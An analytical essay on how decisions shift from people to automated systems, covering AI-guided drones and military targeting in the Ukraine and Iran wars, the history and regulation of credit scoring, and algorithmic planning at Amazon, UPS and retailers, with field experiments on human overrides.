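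The second attack has better evidence. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian officials and specialists learned from the wreckage that the drone had no antenna for remote control and carried a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* investigation. Unencrypted files on computers from such drones included pictures of the terrain and a list of target types.

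*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) puts the attack in the strongest category of autonomy, but people had made much of the decision. Russian operators sent the drone to a specific petrol station, and its software, trained to recognise propane tanks, picked the target during the last part of the flight. The civilians died because the drone then failed to steer around a building, and nobody was in a position to stop it.

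### How much do people still direct?

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, says drones account for 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). So how much control people have over killing in this war depends largely on how armies control drones.

Nearly all of Ukraine's drone guidance was manual in 2024. Ukraine ordered almost 2 million drones that year, and Kateryna Bondar of CSIS could confirm AI guidance in only about 10,000, or 0.5 percent. That share must have risen a great deal since. In about three months of 2026, Ukraine fired more than 10,000 drones of a single model, the Hornet, at targets inside Russia (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). The Hornet's software can detect, track and attack targets by itself.

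Neither figure measures how often a person chose the target, because a drone with AI guidance may still be attacking something that a pilot picked. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that such systems typically did not find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves. Most likely, people in 2026 still choose the target in a large majority of strikes, while the share of strikes they steer all the way to impact is falling quickly. This inference rests on partial evidence and could be out of date within a year.

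### A thousand targets in a day

The United States used AI differently in its 2026 war with Iran, to help staff find targets. Its main system is Maven, built by the software company Palantir. In outline, such a system works like this:

1. Software gathers satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and older intelligence records.
2. Image-recognition models and other programs flag objects or people that resemble known targets.
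3. The system matches these to existing records, ranks them and may suggest a weapon for each.
4. An officer approves or rejects the suggestion.

The officer sees a finished recommendation, so an error from the first step can reach the last one looking like a fact.

American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, according to a Bloomberg report that Keating (2026) cites in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*. One officer approving them all within 24 hours would have had 86 seconds for each, but 21 officers working in parallel could have spent half an hour on each. Covering the day in eight-hour shifts would take 63 people. Planners can also check fixed targets before a war begins. Any shortage of time here comes largely from how many targets commanders want to hit and how many people they assign to check them, unlike in air defence, where it comes from the missile's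 speed.

One of the 1,000 was an elementary school in Minab, where the strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating writes that outdated data in the system was the likely cause. If so, spending longer on the recommendation might not have helped unless someone had also rechecked the evidence behind it. Palantir responded by making the software review its underlying intelligence again before recommending a target. That may well prevent some errors, but it also delegates part of the checking to the software.

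The Israeli magazine *+972* described a more extreme case from the early months of the Gaza war. Its sources said that officers acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. They said officers spent about 20 seconds on each name, although the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied that it let a machine identify militants and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

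Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that approval tends to become automatic because an operator who correctly agrees with the AI pleases everyone, while correctly disagreeing changes nothing. An armed force could change those incentives by rewarding officers who catch errors. But it would first have to find out which rejections were correct, which is hard because it does not strike rejected targets and so has no strike results to examine.

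On 16 September 2026, witnesses warned members of Congress that human approval may not amount to control when AI identifies targets and shortens the time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their concern extended beyond weapons that fire by themselves.

Two days later CNN reported that during the Iran war an American analyst using AI had produced an "entirely false" report that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to board the ship, and planes were already in the air when someone found the mistake. No autonomous weapons were involved, but one of CNN's sources thought the incident had almost started a war.

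People held formal authority at every stage of that operation, but a false report nearly determined what they did. It is unclear exactly how the analyst used the AI or how the error came to light. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford, told Keating that bad analysts existed long before AI, but that AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the data came from. The episode also shows why slower decisions are valuable. Boarding a ship takes hours, so there was time to correct the error, but a missile crew would not have had that time.

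### Who sets the limits?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, began over autonomous weapons and surveillance, but the central issue was who could impose restrictions. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree, and it refused.

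President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could expose the armed forces to sabotage. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington let a separate designation stand while it considered the case. OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the February deadline and said the agreement preserved similar limits.

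Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was too unreliable for them. The company's objection was therefore about reliability, not a principle that machines must never decide to kill, and it should fade as the models improve. Amodei's objection to mass surveillance was different, since better models would make such surveillance more dangerous.

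The Pentagon said it had no interest in either of the forbidden uses, and its Directive 3000.09 already called for human judgment over the use of force. It still objected to a private company having a say in military operations, and it was willing to lose a useful supplier rather than accept the limits. That looks like a strong wish for control, though officials may also have wanted to keep their options open or feared that a supplier would cut them off mid-war. Either way, the wish for control worked against an outside limit on delegation.

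The dispute also did not affect the more common use of AI. *The Washington Post* reported in March that Maven was using Claude to help identify and prioritise targets in Iran. Anthropic's limits allowed this as long as people made the final decision, so even if the company had won completely, officers would not have had more time to check targets.

### The Geneva talks

A treaty could bind all sides at once, which is the remedy that follows from the model of two rivals. In November 2026 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate one on autonomous weapons. The convention has 128 parties (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Halfway through the meeting, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer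 Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

States did not commit to a binding treaty on AI weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened during the final night. An early proposal would have produced a binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning, the draft only committed states to "negotiate" an "instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to those words too. The final version commits states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and does not settle whether it will be legally binding. Løvold supports a treaty and blames both Russia and the United States, but in his account Russia made the last and most stubborn objections.

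A treaty would also have been hard to enforce. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts AI with two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only one of them, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable test for AI would convince experts on both sides. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), Ukraine's Bumblebee drone can work with or without a pilot, so an inspector could examine one on the ground without learning how soldiers use it.

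Wreckage offers some evidence after an attack. The investigation of the Zaporizhzhia drone became public seven weeks after the explosion. In the model of two rivals, that is fast enough to deter cheating. But unencrypted files helped the investigators, and an army could encrypt its files or add a useless antenna to hide a violation.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously*, argues that states should answer for unpredictable weapons and that the companies that build them should also be liable, because existing law relies on a commander's intent. Once jamming isolates a drone, the only human choices left to judge are those made before launch. In Zaporizhzhia, the operators chose a category of target that did not include the people who died. Holding states and companies liable would make delegation riskier for them even where nobody could prove what an operator intended.

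### Will commanders protect human judgment?

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) makes the military case for keeping humans in charge. Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009 and authorised fire at the wrong place, wounding two of his own men. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team had all indicated that the enemy was there. He thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions, but he would not let it decide. A child crouching by the road on a ruined street might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and he believes soldiers can judge which from context but AI cannot. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at sea or high in the air, where the surroundings are simpler.

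If Ramos is right, commanders will keep people involved in strike decisions because doing so wins battles, whether or not they want to keep control. His own story fits this argument poorly, because a human with good information and years of training made the error. He also claims that AI can never acquire this kind of judgment, which is a much stronger claim than that AI lacks it today. Much of the fighting in Ukraine takes place along a front that most civilians have left, where it is easier to tell a soldier from a bystander than on the street in his story.

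McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, describes the opposing fear that battlefield incentives will eliminate human targeting. Hoskins expects a country whose existence is at stake to use whatever works. Maksym Savanevskyi, whose company makes AI for drones, told LB.ua that the development can no longer be stopped, though he has a commercial interest in people believing this.

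So far neither army has simply copied the other. If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, Ukraine tried full autonomy in 2024 and then kept its ban for at least two years. Full autonomy may have worked poorly in the test, or its advantage over pilots may have been too small to justify the risk of hitting Ukraine's own troops. Russia's autonomous targeting will add pressure to relax the ban only if it starts to win engagements that piloted drones lose.

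Human approval is likely to disappear first on drone flights beyond the reach of a cable and through heavy jamming, where an operator can't stay in contact. A commander there can only launch without human approval of the strike or not launch. An army that refuses to launch will leave those targets standing while its enemy attacks the army's own equivalents.

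## Who lost control when lenders adopted credit scores?

A loan decision can safely take a week, so lenders had time to keep people making the decisions, but over about forty years American consumer lenders largely handed them to statistical formulas. Loan officers lost the most control. They had little power to stop the change because, unlike the floor members of the New York Stock Exchange, they didn't own the business they worked in. Executives gained control at first, but in mortgages much of it then passed to two companies that buy loans.

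### From an officer's opinion to a sum

In the 1950s a loan officer judged an applicant's character and ability to repay by meeting the applicant or reading a form. Josh Lauer's history *Creditworthy* (2017) traces the American interest in borrowers' character to the credit-reporting agencies of the 1840s. *What Lenders See* (Poon, 2012), a history of credit scoring, reports that lenders' policies were often informal and unwritten. Officers relied on rules of thumb, such as taking a second look at anyone whose repayments would exceed 25% of their income. Some turned away whole groups of people, which the trade called blackballing. One banker from Scranton, Pennsylvania, complained that a bank could lose everything it knew about its borrowers when a loan officer died or fell ill, because it had all been in that officer's head.

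A scorecard replaces the loan officer's opinion with a sum of points for the applicant's answers. To build one, analysts collect old loans and look for answers on the application forms that distinguish borrowers who repaid from those who didn't. Montgomery Ward, a large retailer, gave Congress an example. If 90% of good borrowers and 20% of bad ones own their homes, home ownership is a useful predictor. Sex is useless as a predictor if 60% of both groups are men.

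The points below come from three of the eight lines on a sample scorecard that Fair Isaac, the company that pioneered the method, published in 1977. The applicants are invented.

| | Ann | Ben | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in job | 3 years: 30 | 6 months: 35 | 6 years: 38 |
| Bank account | Checking and savings: 34 | None: 10 | Checking only: 28 |
| Credit-bureau record | Nothing bad: 16 | One bad report: −13 | One bad report: −13 |
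| Total | 80 | 32 | 53 |

Suppose head office sets a cut-off of 50 and lets officers overrule the result, with written reasons, if the score is within 5 points of the cut-off, from 45 to 55. Ann gets her loan, Ben doesn't, and an officer decides about Carol. Then head office raises the cut-off to 60, so officers can now overrule only results for scores from 55 to 65. Carol's score of 53 is too low for an officer to consider. Head office has tightened lending in every branch without persuading any officer to be stricter.

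Ben gets more points for six months in his job than Ann gets for three years in hers, which few officers would have expected. Poon thinks that the sample card was probably a composite, but that its points are typical of real results. Fair Isaac's analysts cared whether an answer predicted repayment and didn't need to know why.

Executives could also work out where the cut-off should be. On one scale that Fair Isaac used in the 1970s, applicants scoring 200–219 included ten good borrowers for every bad one, and each further 20 points doubled those odds. If a repaid loan earns $60 and a default costs $900, a lender needs at least 900/60 = 15 good borrowers for every bad one to break even. Eleven loans to people scoring 200–219 would lose $300, while 21 loans to people scoring 220–239 would earn $300. If the profit on a good loan rose to $100, the lender would need odds of only 9 to 1, and the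 lower group would be worth accepting.

### Fifteen years of weak demand

William Fair and Earl Isaac founded their company in 1956 and offered their idea for credit scoring to fifty of the largest lenders. Only one replied, a subsidiary of American Investment, a large finance company. It began using the first commercial scorecards in 1958. By 1969 American Investment had seven scorecards covering about 800 offices. Montgomery Ward signed its first contract in 1960 and eventually had 26 scorecards.

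Banks took longer to adopt credit scores. In *Credit assessment as formalized vaticination*, Rona-Tas says most bankers of the 1940s found the statistics tedious and hard to follow. He also quotes an industry representative who told Congress in 1974 that formal rules would "freeze credit granting criteria into established molds" and make lending look compulsory. Here lenders, rather than their staff, were objecting to losing the power to decide. But the industry was fighting an anti-discrimination law at the time and would have looked for any respectable argument against it.

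The evidence that loan officers resisted is thinner. A retired Fair Isaac executive told Poon that branch staff did not much want to help the analysts who came to copy their files, but they may just have resented the interruption. Rona-Tas points out that credit professionals had a stake in the argument over whether scores were more accurate, because software was making their knowledge less valuable. Officers worried about pay or status would have opposed scoring just as much as those who loved making decisions.

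No one had clearly shown that the formulas predicted better than the officers, either. Most of the evidence came from Fair Isaac. A few studies found that officers were usually wrong when they approved people whom the scorecard had rejected. Rona-Tas finds this unconvincing because the studies ignored cases where officers refused people with passing scores. They also compared the applicants whom officers had approved despite failing scores with the average borrower, when they should have compared them with people who barely passed. Lenders also never learn whether the people they turn away would have repaid. So the officers' doubts about the formulas' quality were reasonable, and greater accuracy can't fully explain why lenders overruled them.

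### A law that made judgment risky

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Amendments in 1976 added race, religion, national origin and age, among other grounds. Fair Isaac and its customers argued unsuccessfully that lenders should be allowed to score applicants on anything that predicted repayment, but they later profited from the restrictions.

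Under the act's rules, a scoring system is statistically sound only if the lender builds it from data on real applicants, validates it by accepted statistical methods and rechecks it periodically. Such a system may award points for age, provided it doesn't count old age against anyone. A lender that relies on officers' judgment has less freedom to consider age.

More important, a bank could show a court that it had applied one formula to everybody, but it could hardly show that forty loan officers had used the same standards. In 1976 the American Bankers Association's magazine told banks that had many consumer loans and no scoring system to start using one "fast, and well". Bob Sanderson, one of Poon's interviewees, said the law pushed lenders who had never accepted scoring to adopt it.

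The law also made overrides riskier. A federal bank regulator announced in 1997 that its examiners would "focus particularly on overrides", and the San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003) treated them as a possible source of unequal treatment in mortgages. An officer who approved Carol despite her score might be using good judgment, but the bank would have to explain why it had rejected other applicants with 53 points.

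### Control moves to the loan buyers

Scoring spread quickly after 1974, especially for credit cards. Card loans are small, and Rona-Tas explains that they are unprofitable if someone has to spend long on each application. With a formula, issuers could screen applicants cheaply enough to offer cards to far more people.

Fair Isaac built each early scorecard from one lender's own records, so it reproduced that lender's past decisions, and the lender's executives chose the cut-off. From the late 1980s, credit bureaus also sold a general score, now known as FICO, that Fair Isaac had designed for all lenders. Lenders that used it could still choose a cut-off, but they no longer determined what the score measured.

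Mortgage lenders gave up more control. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders (Duke University's 2021 history of underwriting, drawing on John Straka's *A Shift in the Mortgage Landscape*, 2000). In 1995 they added FICO scores to their requirements, a decision that Poon's *From New Deal institutions to capital markets* (2009) examines in detail. Automated underwriting systems then built the scores into everyday lending. According to Foote, Loewenstein and Willen's *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*, default predictions from statistical models largely replaced human assessments of mortgage risk during the 1990s.

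News 12, a local American news site, reports that loan officers officially decide, but in practice software does, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac mandate most of that software. Lenders have kept the formal authority to approve a mortgage that neither company will buy, but using it has become expensive because the lender bears the loss if the borrower stops paying.

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, in *Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics*, found that automated underwriting systems let households borrow more, which pushed up house prices. Prices in different places also moved more closely together because many lenders now followed the same standards. Early versions of Fannie Mae's software automated its existing rules, while Freddie Mac's introduced new statistical ones. This difference helped the researchers separate the effect of the new rules from that of faster processing, and they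 found that much of the effect came from the rules.

### What pushed lenders hardest?

Head offices wanted control over their staff from the start, and Fair Isaac sold scorecards as a way to get it. But that wish can't have been enough to make them adopt scorecards, because most lenders declined to buy for about fifteen years. According to an internal company history, lenders became more receptive only from around 1972. That was two years before the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so the law did not start the change, though it probably sped it up a good deal.

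Poon doubts that competition explains why scoring developed in consumer lending, since other kinds of lender faced similar pressure and did not develop it. But business loans are fewer, larger and less alike, so they provide less comparable data for a statistical formula, which weakens Poon's argument. Competition better explains what happened once scoring existed, especially in credit cards, where a lender that paid people to study every application would have had much higher costs than its rivals.

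In mortgage lending, the companies that buy loans probably had the most influence on the adoption of credit scoring. Scoring had been available for 37 years when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac endorsed it, and it became normal within a few years. A lender that didn't want to use it had to give up the main buyers of its loans or keep the risk itself.

It is hard to tell how much executives valued control for its own sake, because an owner interested only in profit would also want to limit loan officers' discretion. *Rise of the Machines*, a presentation about automated lending at a large American car-loan company, summarises earlier research showing that loan officers have incentives to manipulate an applicant's details to get a loan approved.

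### What happens when lenders get discretion back?

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019; final version published 2020) reports an experiment that returned some discretion to lenders. The participants were 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later. All subscribed to Credit2B, a service that scores customers with a neural network and recommends a credit limit for each. From the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half also got a slider to raise or lower the limit based on what they knew about the customer. The rest could depart from the recommendation only as far as their company procedures allowed. None knew they were in an experiment.

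Suppliers with the slider departed further from the machine's advice. They moved credit from some customers to others without lending more overall. Over the next two months, the share of their lending that customers did not repay on time fell by 13% more than in the other group.

All the improvement came from privately held customers with no social media accounts, on whom the model presumably had little data. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones active on social media, and it made repayment worse among customers that many suppliers were competing for. However, total orders also grew by 68% more for suppliers with the slider. These suppliers may have accepted slower payment in return for sales, a trade-off the model could not account for because it predicted only late payment.

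This is decent evidence that people can add something to a good model, but it doesn't compare people with a model alone, since both groups had some discretion. Two months is also a short time to judge credit. Costello sat on an advisory board for the company. Suppliers who deal with a customer every week may know more about the customer than a bank would.

Other lenders have found similar limits to full automation. A Chinese company that lends to small businesses used only human judgment from 2016 to 2020 and only AI from 2021 to mid-2023, according to *The value of Man in AI and Man*. It then returned decisions to loan officers, with AI recommendations to help them. A wish for control is an unlikely reason, because the company had already managed without officers for more than two years. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* that officers at a similar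 lender added more profit when decisions drew on soft information, which is knowledge that is hard to quantify, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers made fairer and more accurate decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically (ASU News, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026).

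Human judgment has lasted best in larger business loans. Managers at commercial lenders often have considerable freedom to change a model's risk score after studying a firm's accounts or talking to its owners. One reason is that lenders can more easily afford human review when the loan is large. Ten hours of an analyst's work at $60 an hour costs $600, which is 30% of a $2,000 personal loan but 0.006% of a $10 million business loan.

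### Europe's right to a human decision

American law made it safer for lenders to rely on a formula, but European law restricts decisions made by a formula alone. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

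The exceptions are broad. A lender may automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract, national or EU law authorises it, or the applicant explicitly consents. If the lender relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the applicant explain their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when choosing whether to offer a contract. The case involved a woman who had been refused a loan and had asked SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, to explain her score. The court rejected the argument, available to credit bureaus for years, that Article 22 didn't apply to them because they only calculated scores and the banks made the decisions. In effect, it found that the bureau held the real authority.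 In February 2025, the same court ruled that people are entitled to a clear explanation of how a company used their data to reach such a result, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough.

The SCHUFA ruling gives lenders a reason to have a person consider more than the score, or at least to appear to. After the judgment, SCHUFA said that most of its customers regarded its scores as important but not usually decisive. That may be true, but lenders would also need to say it to stay outside Article 22. In their guidance, Europe's data-protection authorities try to rule out token reviewers by requiring someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Inspectors would have as much trouble checking this as armies would have checking each other's human approvals.

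There is little direct evidence that Article 22 has slowed automated lending, and its exceptions give little reason to expect that it has. Newer EU rules on consumer credit, due to apply from 20 November 2026, also allow automated assessments, but let borrowers who receive one ask the lender for an explanation and a human review. A lender can therefore let software handle every application and use staff only when an applicant asks for them.

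## What happened when retailers and delivery firms automated planning?

Retailers and delivery firms make huge numbers of small decisions about how much stock to order, what to charge and which route a driver should take. A shop that orders too much detergent learns of the mistake within weeks and answers only to its owners, whereas a lender may have to justify a refusal in court. At Amazon and UPS, senior executives gave many of these small decisions to software once it worked well enough. Some of the employees who had been making them objected, but their superiors could overrule them. Field experiments elsewhere suggest that such employees can be right about particular decisions.

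### One order for detergent

Suppose a shop orders detergent once a week, and its software does the following:

1. It forecasts that the shop will sell 500 bottles next week. Its forecasts typically miss by about 60 bottles (the standard deviation).
2. It works out how much extra to hold in case demand is higher, which is called safety stock. A missed sale loses $3.80 of profit, while an unsold bottle costs $0.20 to keep. The shop should therefore have enough stock in 3.80/(3.80 + 0.20) = 95% of weeks. If the errors follow a bell curve, this takes 1.645 × 60, or about 99 bottles.
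3. It aims for 599 bottles, finds 180 on the shelves and orders 419.

A planner hears that a rival shop is closing for repairs and raises the forecast to 550. The software adds the same safety stock and orders 469 bottles. The table shows what unsold stock and missed sales would then cost in an average week.

| | Demand really averages 500 | Demand really averages 550 |
|---|---|---|
| Software's order | $25 | $38 |
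| Planner's order | $30 | $25 |

The override saves about $13 if the planner is right and costs $5 to $6 if the software is right, so it is worth making if the planner is right more than about three times in ten. A planner who knows something the software doesn't can therefore be wrong more often than right and still be useful.

Planners may also change a forecast for the wrong reason. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, describe a British retailer whose forecasters might raise a figure from 500 to 550 because they wanted enough stock to cover nearly any level of demand. They called the result a forecast, although it already included safety stock. If software then adds its own safety stock, the shop's order includes it twice.

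### Amazon takes its managers' hands off the wheel

Amazon's vendor managers used to decide how much of a brand's products to buy, which warehouses should hold them and what to pay. The manager for Tide, for example, would negotiate the price of detergent and place the orders. The job was prestigious, according to TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from Alex Kantrowitz's book *Always Day One*.

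In 2012 Amazon's senior leaders began to ask whether people needed to do this work. Ralf Herbrich, who joined that November as director of machine learning, led a team that at times had more than 100 scientists. Textbook methods worked for perhaps 1,000 products, but Amazon had 20 million, and many sold only occasionally. The team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with what employees had achieved. When the forecasts were good enough, Amazon showed them to vendor managers on their screens as advice.

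In 2015 Amazon's project became "Hands off the Wheel", and managers were supposed to let the software act. Senior executives set high targets for the share of retail work to be done without human intervention. Managers could still override the software, and at first this was easy. If a brand was planning a marketing campaign, a manager could order more of its products. Managers later had to justify their overrides, which made them reluctant to intervene, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018), a Bloomberg report based largely on accounts from current and former employees. In some cases they needed a senior manager's approval.

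Amazon also automated negotiations with suppliers. From about 2016, a supplier that wanted to offer a short-term discount on the site entered it in an online portal, which accepted or rejected the offer and set how many units Amazon would buy.

Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, told Kantrowitz that buyers lost the freedom to plan their own holiday orders. But she told Bloomberg that the software was "a better model" and that employees were glad to lose the tedious parts of the job. Another employee asked at a meeting whether the staff were working themselves out of a job, and the presenter eventually conceded that the programme would reduce human involvement.

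Vendor managers also competed with Amazon's marketplace, where other businesses sell directly to customers. In 2015 the marketplace overtook the retail team in the value of goods sold. Bloomberg's sources put its operating margin at 10%, against 5% for retail, and said that one marketplace employee could achieve faster growth than a retail team of 15. By 2018 Amazon was merging the two groups. Brands on the marketplace set their own prices and write their own product descriptions, so part of the vendor managers' authority passed to people at other companies rather than to software.

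There was a rare round of layoffs in 2018, and several executives left or changed jobs. Amazon (2020) presented the programme as a way to move people to new products without eliminating jobs. The company had an obvious reason to say so, but TheWrap's *Instead of mass firings, the company assigned displaced workers* recounts that Kantrowitz looked up former vendor managers and also found that many had taken new roles at Amazon. Having another job to go to probably made them less inclined to resist the automation.

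Employees who maintained the software gained influence. When the software forecast sales of white socks poorly, Herbrich ordered a review of its inputs. The review found 58,000 colour categories, partly because of misspellings. Herbrich's team solved the problem by standardising the categories, which corrected all the orders for socks instead of the one that a vendor manager could have corrected.

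### UPS tells its drivers where to go next

A UPS driver in the United States makes about 140 to 160 stops a day. From the 1970s, the company gave each area a "base route", a standard path through its streets, and taught drivers to adjust it using their own judgment. Its ORION software (On Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation) took over most of that adjustment. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) gives the company's side of the story, since all five authors worked there.

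A team followed the first version's routes by car for several months and concluded that drivers couldn't use them. Drivers would have been right to refuse these routes, which had no consistent pattern from day to day and ignored how loaders had arranged the van. Drivers would have wasted time searching for packages, and some businesses would have received deliveries at the end of the day, when they expected only collections. The maps were also inaccurate.

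For the second version, the engineers built the base route into the calculation. If a customer was normally between the third and tenth stop, the software added a penalty for visiting them much earlier or later, and weighed it against travel, waiting and late deliveries. It also penalized left turns and zigzagging across busy streets. In October 2007 the vice president of industrial engineering stopped a demonstration ride halfway through to ask whether "all these years we have been telling our drivers to do the wrong thing".

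UPS worked hard to persuade managers and drivers to accept ORION, its routing software. Managers played a computer game in which they tried to find better routes than ORION, and drivers had to take two simulated rides before they switched. One member of the rollout team, a driver for 12 years, wrote of looking like a fool to operations managers but winning drivers over with the results. Holland and colleagues concede that some drivers could do better than ORION and that a small percentage of drivers and managers still disliked it. Other drivers welcomed having less to work out. Because UPS managers wrote the paper, it may well understate the conflict.

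The number of UPS drivers using ORION rose from 21 in 2008 to 1,697 in 2012 and about 55,000 in 2016. The system cost $295 million and had saved $320 million by the end of 2015. UPS expected it to save 100 million miles and $300–400 million a year once every driver used it. An internal unit reporting to the chief financial officer checked the estimates. If each driver works 250 days a year, the expected savings come to about 7 miles and $22 to $29 per driver per day, which mattered to UPS but which an individual driver would hardly notice.

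Drivers' objections probably account for little of the nine years between the demonstration ride and full deployment. Correcting the data and training people took six working days per route, or 330,000 days for all 55,000 routes. That was enough work to occupy the 700-person rollout team for almost two years. UPS also expected to need four or five years to connect ORION to its other systems.

UPS automated in stages, partly to make the change easier to accept. While it changed the routes, it let planners keep deciding which packages went in which van. In 2012, drivers accepted a suggested order for their deliveries. Around the end of the rollout, they still saw only the order, according to Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*. UPS added turn-by-turn directions in 2019 and later began recalculating routes during the day, Business Review reports.

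### When did overrides make money?

Planners often override forecasting software. Fildes and Goodwin studied more than 60,000 forecasts at four British-based companies, where people adjusted 75% of the software's forecasts on average. Planners at a food manufacturer adjusted 91%. The retailer's four forecasters changed only 8%, but they had 26,000 forecasts to make each week.

At the three companies other than the retailer, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by only 3.6 points. Big changes usually helped, probably because people made them only when they had solid information. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) confirmed that small changes did little good and often did harm. Lowering a forecast worked much better than raising it, and more than a third of the upward changes went in the wrong direction. If the companies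 had banned upward changes, the error would have fallen by more than 20 points.

Fildes and Goodwin suspected that forecasters made many small changes to show that they were still doing their job. A consultant told them that people in review meetings change more of the early forecasts than the late ones, because by the end they are tired and feel they have done enough to justify the meeting. This looks like a wish to be involved, like that of the laboratory volunteers who accepted an imperfect model once they could adjust it slightly, but it could equally be a wish to look useful to the boss. Later evidence is less favourable to planners. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments helped for only just over half of products. It found little sign that planners made good use of information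 the software lacked.

Supermarket managers were right to override their ordering software, which ignored the cost of handling stock inside the shop. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (Van Donselaar et al., 2010) examined 19,417 combinations of product and store at five supermarkets. Managers took the handling cost into account and regularly moved orders from busy days to quiet ones. The researchers then turned these habits into a formula that could replace the managers' overrides. It spread the work more evenly than the managers did while holding a similar amount of stock.

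Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha measured how buyers' decisions to overrule software affected profits at an American car-parts retailer, in a 2020 experiment described in George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The software flagged slow-selling products for removal from particular stores, and the buyers rejected more than half of its recommendations. For 12 months, across more than 30,000 products, the company followed the buyers' decisions in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. Following the buyers reduced profits by 5.77% overall but raised them by more than 23% for products new to the market. Software has no sales history to learn from when a product is new, but buyers can ask suppliers how it is selling.

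In a later experiment, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025), profits were 4.92% higher when a spare-parts chain's merchants could change the forecasts that went into its stock software than when they could not. These merchants adjusted the forecasts and left the remaining calculations to the software, whereas the buyers in the 2020 experiment overrode the software's output. That may explain why human intervention did better in the later experiment, although the two tasks also differed in other ways.

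Even in this trial, which covered 24 merchants and 17,476 products, most overrides earned little. The web appendix by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele ranks the products by gross profit from the year before. The top fifth accounted for 97% of the gain from overrides, and overrides lost money among some of the less profitable products. Yet for established products, merchants changed 79% of the forecasts in the less profitable half, almost as many as the 82% in the more profitable half. Either they couldn't tell where their judgment was valuable, or they didn't want to leave the other forecasts alone.

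Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, tried to predict which overrides would be bad. Its software sets most prices, but managers can offer bigger discounts. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments. In the first, the company identified the half of these discounts that it predicted would be worst and blocked a random selection of them for 15 days without the managers' knowledge. Profit on the affected products rose by 237%, a figure inflated because some of them had been losing money.

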